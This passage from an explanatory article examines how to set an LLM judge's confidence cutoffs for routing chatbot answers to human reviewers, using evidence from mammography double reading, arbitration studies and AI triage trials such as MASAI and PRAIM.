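In one of the paper's controls on HotpotQA, giving the judge the search prompt with no search results raised coverage from 5% to 57%. This suggests that about three quarters of the coverage gained with web search came from asking again with a different prompt, although the paper attributes the gain to the web evidence.

The last column corrects for searching over many pairs of thresholds. With 1,000 labeled cases there can be up to a million pairs, and the ordinary bound is valid only for a pair chosen in advance. Dividing the 5% chance of error among all the pairs restores the guarantee but can remove most of the coverage. This correction is stricter than necessary because neighboring pairs let the judge decide nearly the same cases, so a valid method could reach coverage somewhere between the two columns.

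The paper's main results use the uncorrected thresholds because the average error rate stayed under the limit in every test. But individual runs can still exceed the limit too often. If the error rate averages 18% and has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, about one run in six will exceed a 20% limit, rather than one in twenty.

A 20% limit is also very loose. At 5%, the same judge settled 12% of the TriviaQA cases and almost none of the others. More labels help, but with diminishing returns. With the 20% limit, coverage on HotpotQA was 55% with 200 labels, 70% with 500, 74% with 1,000 and 77% with 1,500.

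### What the guarantee leaves out

All these bounds assume that future cases come from the same source as the labeled ones. Small departures may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on chat replies from one group of models and tested them on replies from another. The judges still met the target more than 90% of the time. But no bound covers a new kind of question or a new version of the judge, so the company has to keep checking after launch.

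The bounds are also valid only if the labels are correct. Suppose the people labeling the chatbot's answers are as fallible as the company's reviewers, who miss 20% of faulty answers and fail 5% of sound ones. Under the narrow zone, the judge passes 90 faulty answers and 9,610 sound ones a day. The labelers would count about 550 false passes, but about 480 of those would be sound answers they had labeled wrongly. The company would conclude that its judge passes about six times as many faulty answers as it really does. Calibration labels therefore need more care than everyday reviews. For example, two people could label each answer independently, with a third settling disagreements.

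The definition of a right answer matters just as much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* mostly used a language model to decide whether an answer matched the reference. With exact matching instead, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 56% to 0% at a 15% error limit.

None of these studies measured human review. Li and colleagues escalated to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues gave no verdict when their last judge was unsure, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* excluded the cases it flagged for people. A guarantee about the cases a judge settles doesn't cover the rest. In the narrow zone, reviewers who miss 20% of faulty answers would let another 19 through each day.

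### A separate limit for each cutoff

A single error rate also combines false passes and false fails, which can hide a serious problem. Under the narrow zone, the judge decides 128 faulty answers a day without escalating them, and it passes 90 of them, or 70%. The overall error rate is low only because sound answers are so common.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), an early method for choosing thresholds with a guaranteed error rate, left separate control of the two errors to future work. Rava and Gang control them separately by setting one limit on the share of settled faulty cases that pass and another on the share of settled sound cases that fail. Their method checks every pair of cutoffs against both limits and combines the pairs that meet them into one rule with the smallest gray zone. It doesn't need to check the pairs in a fixed order, and it needs no correction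 for the number of pairs.

Rava and Gang tested their method on COMPAS, a data set for predicting which criminal defendants will reoffend, with a 25% limit on each of two error rates. A conventional method that had to decide every case kept one rate mostly under the limit, but the other was well above it. Their method typically kept both under the limit by leaving some cases undecided.

Their guarantee still holds if faults become more or less common, as long as faulty and sound cases each look the same as before. If faults in the chatbot's answers became twice as common, the share of faulty answers among those passed would rise from 0.93% to about 1.9%, but the 70% figure would stay the same.

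The disadvantage is that each of their error rates depends on both cutoffs. If the company stopped failing answers automatically, the 70% would become 100%, even though no additional faulty answer had passed. To set the cutoffs one at a time, the company can limit two other rates:

- For the lower cutoff, start with the lowest scores and move up, calculating an upper bound on the share of passed answers that are faulty.
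- For the upper cutoff, start with the highest scores and move down, calculating an upper bound on the share of failed answers that are sound.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, both hold with at least 95% confidence.

Certifying the lower cutoff takes far more labels than certifying the upper one. With the company's cheapest zone, from 0.019 to 0.288, 0.2% of passed answers are faulty and 55% of failed answers are sound, within the limits of 0.3% and 60%. To have about an even chance of certifying those limits, the company would need roughly 12,000 labeled answers below the lower cutoff, but only a little over 400 above the upper one. With 3,000 labels below the lower cutoff, it would expect to find 6 faulty answers. That gives an upper bound of 0.43% on the faulty rate, so the company could promise a limit of 0.5% but not 0.3%.

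A company that wants the cheapest zone and doesn't need to promise an error rate can use fewer labels, because it only has to estimate how often answers near each cutoff are faulty and then apply the cost formulas. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) similarly recommends collecting more human ratings where a model's ratings predict them poorly.

Suppose the company labels 300 answers scored 0.02 and finds 6 faulty. The true rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the company can't tell whether it is above the 1.9% cutoff. But that hardly matters, because passing and reviewing cost almost the same near the cutoff.

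The company should test any adjustment that changes all its scores at once on fresh labels before using the new scores to set a cutoff. Li and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme. When fitted on small labeled sets, it made JEV's probabilities more accurate on new short answers but less accurate on both ordinary and hard pairs.

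## Designing the human review: what double reading of mammograms shows

Calibration determines which cases go to people, but the final errors also depend on how those people review them. Breast screening has unusually good records of this. In many European programs, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. Some programs also estimate what their readers missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening failed to find them.

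### Three rules for disagreement

If neither reader wants a recall, the woman returns to routine screening. If both do, the program usually recalls her. When they disagree, programs follow one of three rules:

- Recall the woman if either reader wants to.
- Hold a consensus meeting of the two readers or a larger group.
- Let a third reader decide.

When two readers disagree about a mammogram, the case goes to arbitration, either by a meeting or by a third reader. These disagreements are the gray zone in screening programs, so its size depends on who is reading. De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, measured agreement between 81 pairs of readers in Scotland. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. A pair at 0.4 would send 36 more cases per 1,000 to the third reader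 than a pair at 0.8.

A manager who finds this gray zone too wide can narrow it only by changing the readers, their training or their instructions, because there is no cutoff to move.

### What a second reader adds

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues followed 99,013 Dutch screenings in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Neither reader saw the other's decision, and the program recalled every woman either reader flagged.

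| | First reader | Added by the second reader | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 (3.0%) | 612 | 3,540 (3.6%) |
| Cancers found | 616 (6.2 per 1,000) | 82 | 698 (7.0 per 1,000) |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 21.0% | 13.4% | 19.7% |

The decision to add a second reader depends on the middle column of the last row. The program recalled 7.5 women for each additional cancer, compared with 4.8 for each cancer the first reader found. This difference is easy to miss if we compare only the first and last columns, because the overall yield hardly fell.

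The additional cancers were also less dangerous on average. Among the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. Some might never have caused harm. A second reviewer of chatbot answers could likewise find mostly minor errors, so the company should estimate the value of catching those errors separately from the value of catching the ones the first reviewer finds.

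In an earlier Dutch study of 106,093 screenings, double reading raised sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6% (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number*). The second reader added 148 recalls and 37 cancers, so 25% of the added recalls found cancer, compared with 37% of the first reader's recalls. These readers used film, recalled far fewer women and discussed their disagreements, but the added recalls were again less likely to find cancer.

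Whether a second reader is worth the money is disputed. Coolen and colleagues put the cost of a screening at €66, less than a tenth of which goes to the radiologists. If the two readers earn the same, the second readings cost at most about €4,000 per additional cancer, not counting follow-up tests. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, which models a different program, estimates that finding each additional cancer cost about twice as much as finding the average cancer with one reader.

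The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) combine several studies, mostly of film mammography. Per 100,000 screenings, double reading with arbitration found 37 more cancers than single reading, with 482 more recalls and 48 fewer interval cancers. Ten members of the guideline panel called the benefit small and nine called it moderate.

### What arbitration recovers and loses

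Arbitration can reduce the recall rate below that of a single reader. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women in England. The first reader recalled 4.76% of them, and at least one reader recalled 6.19%. After arbitration, 4.08% were recalled. The second reader alone found 627 of the 7,055 cancers that screening detected. The data don't include cancers that screening missed, so they can't show how many women with cancer the arbitrators decided not to recall.

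Smaller audits have the same gap. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) reports on a third reader's decisions in Coventry and the surrounding area, but leaves the follow-up of dismissed women to a future audit. In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston report on two years of consensus meetings in Northern Ireland.

Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) provide the missing follow-up in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, which traced 487,118 women in Norway. Each reader gave a score from 1 (normal) to 5, and any score of 2 or more sent the case to a consensus meeting.

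| | Disputed cases | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 5,635 | 1,519 (27%) | 128 | 8.4% |
| Northern Ireland | 815 | 312 (38%) | 40 | 12.8% |
| Norway | 35,818 | 8,810 (25%) | 697 | 7.9% |

The Norwegian meetings dismissed 27,008 disputed cases. Of the women in these cases, 340 (1.3%) were later diagnosed with cancer, 97 between screenings (interval cancers) and 243 at the next screening. The meetings separated the cases well, since cancer was six times as common among the women they recalled. But the women whose cases were dismissed, including a few whom both readers had flagged, had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer as women whose mammograms both readers had considered normal.

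Some of the 340 cancers grew later or were in the other breast, so the meetings didn't necessarily miss all of them. If the dismissed women had developed cancer at the same rate as women whom neither reader flagged, they would have had about 150 cases.

These figures give rough estimates of the two error rates in the cost formulas. If the meetings missed all 340 cancers, their miss rate on disputed cases was 33%. If they missed only the 190 or so above the expected number, it was about 22%. They recalled 23% of the women who had no cancer. The chatbot example assumes that reviewers miss 20% of faulty answers and fail only 5% of sound ones, which may be optimistic for cases chosen because they are hard.

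If reviewers missed 33% of bad answers and failed 23% of sound ones, the company's cheapest gray zone would shrink from 0.019–0.288 to about 0.05–0.16, and reviewers would get 500 answers a day instead of 1,700. A recall only leads to more tests, so screening readers can be more cautious than people who make a final decision. Still, the company should measure its reviewers' errors on escalated cases, because their average error rate across easy and hard cases will understate how often they err on the escalated ones.

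### When both readers agree and are wrong

Arbitration can't help a woman whose cancer both readers missed. In Norway, 735 of the 911 interval cancers followed two normal readings, so those cases never went to arbitration. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammograms. If that share applies to the Norwegian cases, both readers overlooked roughly 150 to 180 visible cancers, which is more than all the interval cancers found after the readers disagreed and arbitration dismissed the case.

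In the Dutch data, the two readers often missed the same cancers. Coolen and colleagues counted 866 cancers, including interval cancers, of which the first reader found 71%. If the second reader had been equally good and the two readers' mistakes had been unrelated, the second would have found about 178 (71%) of the 250 cancers the first missed. The second reader actually found 82 (33%). Part of the shortfall comes from cancers that nobody could have seen at the time, and the rest from cancers that are hard for any reader to see.

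Someone with a different job can find some of the cancers that both radiologists miss. In Duijm and colleagues' study, two radiographers, the staff who take the mammograms, also read every case. They flagged 713 that the radiologists had passed. Two radiologists then looked at these again and recalled 122 women, of whom 36 had cancer, a yield of 30%, which was higher than the second radiologist's. Of the other 591 women, 28 also had cancer, so recalling all 591 would have had a yield of only 5%.

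The chatbot company could copy this by letting someone outside the review team, such as a customer support worker, flag answers that the judge and reviewers have passed. A random audit sample would also find some shared misses, but each would take many more readings to find.

### Whether the second reviewer sees the first verdict

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used data on 1,119,191 women to compare English screening centers that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader with centers that didn't. All the centers arbitrated disagreements.

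At a woman's first screening, the second reader supported a recall 74.7% of the time when the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time whether the decision was visible or hidden. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some recalls but not decisions to pass a case. When they copied a recall, the case skipped arbitration.

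When second readers couldn't see the first reader's decision, the final recall rate was 3.96%, compared with 4.16% when they could. Of the women recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6%. The share of women with a detected cancer was about the same. Some of the difference in recall rates reflects differences between centers, because first readers also recalled fewer women where their decisions were hidden. But in an analysis of six centers that used both methods, the recall rate was also lower with hidden decisions.

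Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which hiding the first reader's decision had a different effect. The program also handled disagreement differently, recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. Hiding the first decision raised sensitivity from 75.5% to 83.1% and the recall rate from 2.9% to 3.3%. Second readers could only add recalls under this rule, so the increase suggests that those who saw the first decision had been copying decisions not to recall. The English second readers did not do this. The two studies differ on which decisions readers copy, but in both, seeing the first decision made the second reading less independent.

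Letting second readers choose whether to see the first opinion doesn't solve the problem. The Scottish second readers began without it but could look at it. They agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. De Vries and colleagues couldn't tell who had looked, and found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected. They suggest showing new readers the first opinion as training. A company that trains reviewers this way shouldn't count their verdicts as second opinions.

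The simplest design is to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded one. The company can then check how many faults only one reviewer finds. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* puts the expected miss rate for one reader at about 10% of the cancers that a center finds. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) reports that one of the two readers missed 57 of 670 cancers at King's College Hospital in London. If the company's figure is near zero, it could mean that one reviewer is enough or that the second is copying the first.

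### One reviewer or two

Of the chatbot company's 500 daily answers scored 0.10, 50 are faulty. A reviewer with the error rates assumed earlier passes 10 of the faulty answers and about 428 of the 450 sound ones. If either reviewer can fail an answer alone, the second needs to read only these 438 or so, because the first has already failed the rest.

A second reviewer who found 8 of the 10 remaining faults would prevent harm worth 800 reviews. The company would pay for 438 more reviews and lose about 21 more sound answers, worth another 214 reviews. The net gain would be worth about 150 reviews a day. If the second reviewer found only a third of the faults that the first missed, as in the Dutch study, the net loss would be worth about 320 reviews a day. The company would break even if the second reviewer found 6.5 of the 10 faults on average.

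At these prices, a second reading of answers scored 0.02 would cost more than it could save. It would take about 1,120 reviews to look for 5 faulty answers, which together cost as much as 480 reviews. The company should therefore try second readings on a sample of the answers scored 0.10 and count how many of the first reviewer's misses they find.

Who reviews a case also matters. Among the eight radiologists in Duijm and colleagues' study, sensitivity ranged from 51.5% to 75.0%, and months of experience were not linked to the number of cancers found. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught. Double reading narrowed the sensitivity range to between 62.0% and 77.0%, so it partly offsets the effect of assigning a case to a weak reader. According to the European guidelines, double reading also helps more when the readers are less experienced.

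A second reviewer with different training may find more cancers than a second expert. If the program had recalled everyone the readers flagged, one radiologist and two radiographers would have reached a sensitivity of 75.2%, compared with 68.8% for two radiologists. The mixed team would also have recalled more women, 1.96% compared with 1.39%.

### Who breaks ties

*Review of the evidence on the use of arbitration or consensus* (Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, 2017) covered 26 studies and found no evidence that group meetings miss fewer cancers than a single third reader, though some screening centers prefer meetings for that reason. Third readers recalled between 27% and 50% of the cases they saw, and meetings between 31% and 66%, so the choice of people and instructions may matter more than the format.

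In meetings, one dominant member can overrule the others, and people may say what they think the group wants to hear. Hackney and colleagues describe a study that avoided these problems by combining separate verdicts with a voting rule. Larger groups found more cancers and made fewer unnecessary recalls, but they were reading a test set, where their decisions had no consequences for patients.

A single third reviewer is preferable to a group meeting for settling disagreements, because it takes less work and there is no clear difference in accuracy. If two reviewers with the assumed error rates read all 500 answers scored 0.10, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 59 a day. A third reviewer would add 59 reviews, while a meeting of four people would add about 235, even if each person spent no longer on a case than a reviewer working alone.

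The third reviewer should also give a verdict before seeing the other two verdicts. The Scottish arbitrators saw both earlier opinions, which could lead to the same deference to senior colleagues. Meetings are more useful for training, or for revising the rubric when a type of case keeps causing disagreement.

### What one reviewer can decide alone

A reviewer who can send a case to arbitration has less power than one who can settle it. The Norwegian records make it possible to estimate what would have happened under three rules. The higher cancer figures are based on the assumption that recalling the dismissed women would have found every cancer that appeared later.

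| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Recall only if both readers flag the case | 14,204 (2.9%) | 2,327 to 2,381 |
| Hold a meeting if either reader flags it (actual rule) | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 |
| Recall if either reader flags it | 50,022 (10.3%) | 3,024 to 3,418 |

Requiring both readers to agree would have avoided 5,576 recalls but missed at least 643 cancers, or about 9 recalls avoided per cancer missed. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have added 30,242 recalls and found at most 394 more cancers, or at least 77 extra recalls per additional cancer found. A program would choose this rule only if it considered a missed cancer at least as bad as 76 unnecessary recalls.

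These estimates assume that readers would flag the same cases under every rule, which is unlikely. A Norwegian reader can score a case 2 ("probably benign") knowing that a meeting will follow. The Dutch readers knew that any flag meant a recall, and together they flagged 3.6% of women, compared with 10.3% in Norway. The programs differ in other ways too, but a company that changes its rule for disagreement should expect its reviewers' verdicts to change, and should measure their error rates again.

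For the chatbot company, a reviewer's decision to fail an answer may be final, with no further test to show that the answer was sound. Letting either reviewer fail an answer alone therefore makes sense only where harmful errors have very serious consequences. Elsewhere, either reviewer should be able to send an answer to the third reviewer, even after the other has passed it.

Some programs also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall. The Norwegian meetings dismissed 3,234 of these 14,204 cases, and 54 of those women were later diagnosed with cancer. In Plymouth, Omidiji and colleagues report that the recall rate for women at their first screening fell from 12.4% to 8.4% after the center began holding meetings on nearly all such recalls, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 women did not fall. Morrell and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Gateshead, though the national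 target for recalls changed at the same time.

If reviewers reject too many sound answers, it is worth adding a third review of the answers that both reviewers rejected. This won't catch faulty answers that both reviewers passed.

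## Letting the machine settle cases alone: AI triage in mammography

Many screening programs have too few radiologists to read every mammogram twice, so they have tried giving part of the work to AI. The AI scores each exam for how suspicious it looks. A program can use the score to decide how many people read the exam, or to settle the exam with no human reader. Good results from using AI to set the number of readers don't show that it can safely settle exams alone.

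*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies covering about a million exams. The designs of these and other recent studies differ mainly in who still looks at low-scoring exams.

| What the AI does | Who reads low-score exams | Who decides on high-score exams |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts exams into one reading or two | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
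| Replaces one of the two readers | One radiologist | One radiologist, with others settling disagreements |
| Tags likely normal exams and alerts readers to suspicious ones | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Checks exams that the readers have passed | Two radiologists | A panel of senior readers |
| Clears low scores | Nobody | One or two radiologists |
| Clears low scores and recalls high ones | Nobody | Nobody |

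The AI settles cases alone only in the last two rows.

Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI halves the number of first readings done by humans, but every disagreement between the AI and the remaining radiologist goes to arbitration. In Sossavi and colleagues' review, arbitration fell by 21% in a Swedish trial but rose by 270% and 305% in two large simulations. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated the same change with Google's AI on British mammograms and found that reading time fell by only 32%.

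### MASAI: one reader or two

The strongest evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading without AI. The AI gave each exam in the first group a score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain how the score set the number of readers:

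- One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read exams scored 10.
- The software flagged the top 1%, scored above 9.8, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Readers could see the score. On exams scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious areas after reading the images unaided.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, on interval cancers. The counts of interval cancers are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

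| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

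In the AI group, screening found 338 of 420 cancers, counting the 82 interval cancers as misses. Screening found 76 more cancers than in the double-reading group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Two randomly chosen groups should have about the same number of cancers, so apart from chance, the other 65 were probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later round or that would never have caused symptoms. The 76 extra cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which haven't yet invaded surrounding tissue and sometimes never do. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type.

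Every exam in MASAI had at least one human reader, so the AI settled none alone and its coverage was zero. The trial supports dropping the second reader for about 92% of exams, under conditions that included the following: radiologists saw risk scores and marks on the images, most of them were experienced, and a single hospital unit did all the reading. The trial had no group in which low-scoring exams went without a human reader. A chatbot company that copied MASAI would need at least 10,000 human reviews a day.

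### What the single reader found

Lång and colleagues grouped the first 40,000 or so women in the AI arm by score, which gives some idea of what a program would lose by removing the last reader too.

| AI score | Exams | Cancers found | Exams per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Automatically clearing exams with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings and missed 6 of the 244 cancers. Keeping a reader for these exams therefore takes about 5,000 readings for each cancer found. Another reason to keep a reader, according to Lång and colleagues, is that the law and ethics of AI reading alone are still unsettled.

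Readers also use information that isn't in the images. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were recalled because they had reported symptoms, such as a lump. A program that cleared exams by score would have to send women with symptoms to a human reader whatever their score. The chatbot company has similar cases, such as answers that users have complained about.

In this part of the trial, the software flagged 490 exams at the top of its scale. These exams contained more than half of all the cancers found, so the score was excellent at ranking exams. But radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought back the other 301 as well, and the only extra cancers it could have found were those the radiologists had wrongly dismissed.

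### Decision referral and the PRAIM study

*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed going further than MASAI. In its "decision referral" approach, the AI settles the exams it is sure about, whether they look normal or suspicious, and leaves the uncertain ones, in the gray zone between two cutoffs, to a radiologist. According to Hospital Healthcare, the AI could have settled 60.7% of the past German exams it was tested on.

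Sossavi and colleagues report that the combination of AI and a radiologist found 2,508 cancers, compared with 2,439 for a radiologist alone, and recalled fewer women. However, the comparison was with a single reader, while German screening uses two.

PRAIM tested a milder version in everyday practice. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), whose team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the AI, describe it in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study followed 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, and analyzed 461,818 of them. Vara's software had two cutoffs:

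- Below the lower one, it tagged the exam "normal" in the radiologist's worklist.
- Above the upper one, it prepared an alert, which appeared only if the radiologist had judged the exam normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to reconsider.

Exams in between had no label. Two radiologists read every exam, including those tagged normal, and any exam that either found suspicious went to a meeting for a decision. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's software to report on it.

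The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, and 1.5% scored high enough for an alert. In the AI group, 3,959 exams passed the upper cutoff. Radiologists had already judged many of these suspicious, so they saw the alert on only 2,233. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. More than a third of these recalls resulted in a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in seven in the whole AI group.

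Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. The true number is probably lower, because the other reader may have flagged some of them independently. It is also not yet known how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected.

Showing the alert only after a verdict would also suit the chatbot company. The reviewer would first read the answer without help, and would see the judge's alert only when about to pass an answer with a high score. This would add no reviews, only time spent reconsidering.

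### Readers who chose when to use AI

PRAIM was observational. Radiologists decided exam by exam whether to use the AI software, and they could see the "normal" tag before deciding. Some read the normal exams in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the old software had a better zoom and partly because meetings ran more smoothly when everyone used the same program. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had a normal tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. A larger share of the control group's exams were likely to show cancer, which made AI look worse at finding it.

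To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each exam was to be read with AI, given its tag and the radiologists reading it. They then gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
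| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction raised the gain in cancers found from 7% to 17.6%, and turned a recall rate 16% higher than the control group's into one 2.5% lower. Recalls probably shifted that much because teams that recall many women also used AI more. A placebo analysis, which should have found no effect, found a difference of only 0.8%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. That is reassuring, but no weighting can fully correct for factors the researchers didn't record, such as a reader switching software because an exam looked difficult. The recall finding depends heavily on the correction, so MASAI, which needed none, is better evidence of how AI affects recalls.

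### If nobody had read the normal exams

Among the 154,891 exams tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these exams, the program would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and 56.7% fewer readings.

The gain came from the exams that people still read, where they had alerts and the control group didn't, not from leaving exams unread. A program deciding whether to stop reading normal exams should compare 16.7% with the 17.6% it would get by keeping the alerts and reading everything. In the uncorrected counts, the difference is the 20 cancers, each of which took about 15,500 readings and 95 recalls to find with two readers per exam.

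The count of 20 may be too low. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 exams with the same tag. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. The difference could be due to chance, to how readers chose their software, or to readers looking less carefully at exams marked "normal". In the last case, a count made while readers can see the tag understates what they would find without it. This is another reason to hide the judge's verdicts from reviewers when testing whether it can pass answers alone.

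The share of reading time saved would also be smaller than the share of readings saved. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged normal, 30 seconds on unlabeled ones and 99 seconds on those with an alert. The averages were 39 seconds for exams tagged normal and 67 seconds for all the others, so the normal exams made up more than half of the readings but less than half of the reading time. Sossavi and colleagues describe the difference between 67 and 39 seconds as a fall in reading time with AI, but both averages come from the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

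### Counting the cancers that people would have caught

PRAIM has no figures yet on interval cancers, so we don't know how many cancers both the AI and the radiologists cleared. The same cutoff can look dangerous or safe depending on whether such cancers are counted against it. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested the effect of clearing exams scored 1 to 5 in a sample with many added cancers. This would have cleared 54% of the exams, including 89 with cancer. But 74 of the 89 were interval cancers, which radiologists had also cleared, so the cutoff would have added only 15 misses.

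In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation in screening mammography*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) based a method for choosing a cutoff on this distinction. They scored 114,229 past mammograms from one medical center in California with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. Within a year of screening, 864 women were diagnosed with cancer. Radiologists had recalled 716 of them and missed 148.

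Suppose the AI clears every exam scored 0.20 or less. This removes 75% of the reading, but the cleared exams include 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of these, so the AI adds 141 misses. Radiologists may also find some cancers above the cutoff that they used to miss, because they would have fewer exams to read and a higher proportion of them would contain cancer. They had missed 66 cancers above the cutoff. If they found 30% of these, the added misses would fall from 141 to 121.

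With a cutoff of 0.05, the AI removes 36% of the reading and adds 30 misses. Radiologists had missed 129 cancers in the remaining exams, and finding 30% of those would more than make up for the 30 added misses. Bernstein and colleagues chose the 30% only as an illustration. Their counts also let us calculate how much better radiologists would have to be at each cutoff to keep the total number of misses the same.

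| Cutoff | Reading removed | Cancers cleared | Of these, caught by radiologists before | Missed before in the remaining exams | Share of those they must now find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 | 142 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | Impossible |

At a cutoff of 0.20, the program would miss 75 more cancers than before, even if radiologists found every cancer they used to miss. Even with that improvement, any cutoff of 0.12 or higher would increase misses, so with this model and these readers, a program can't clear more than about 60% of exams without missing more cancers.

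MASAI offers a rough check on the 30%. Interval cancers fell by 12% in that trial, possibly by chance, and the readers had marks on the images to help them. If 12% is a reasonable guess, it would justify a cutoff of about 0.03, which would remove a fifth of the reading. A program that wants a higher cutoff should first measure how its own radiologists read the remaining exams, as Bernstein and colleagues recommend.

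Clearing exams would also spare some women needless tests. At a threshold of 0.05, the cleared exams include those of 2,444 women whom radiologists had recalled and who didn't have cancer. That is 81 needless recalls avoided for every cancer in the cleared exams that radiologists would have caught.

The same reasoning applies to the chatbot company. With its cheapest gray zone, the company passes 8,000 answers automatically, 16 of which are faulty. Reviewers who miss 20% of faulty answers would have caught about 13 of these, but also rejected about 400 sound answers. The cost formulas already include both effects.

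To make this comparison, a screening program needs a human verdict on every exam that the AI would have cleared. Bernstein and colleagues had these verdicts because radiologists had read all the exams. Once a program lets the AI clear exams alone, it stops collecting verdicts on them, so it should collect them while radiologists still read every exam.

### Clearing exams in practice

Sossavi and colleagues pooled five studies of sorting or clearing exams by AI score and found that recalls fell by 11% while the number of cancers found stayed about the same. Four of the five were simulations on past exams, in which clearing an exam cancels any recall that followed it and radiologists' decisions about the other exams can't change. The researchers had also set the cutoffs to keep the number of cancers found steady. In MASAI, the only study with live reading, the recall rate rose slightly.

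A Spanish trial has since tested automatic clearing with live reading. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI cleared about two thirds of exams and radiologists read the rest with AI support. This approach found 15% more cancers than standard reading and raised recalls by nearly 15%. The trial applied both methods to the same women, so radiologists still gave the cleared exams a standard reading and could recall anyone the AI had wrongly passed.

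The rise in recalls suggests that people read differently when they know that the easy exams have been removed. The chatbot company should expect the same of its reviewers. If they know that every answer they see is suspect, they may fail more good answers than they did when the company measured their error rates.

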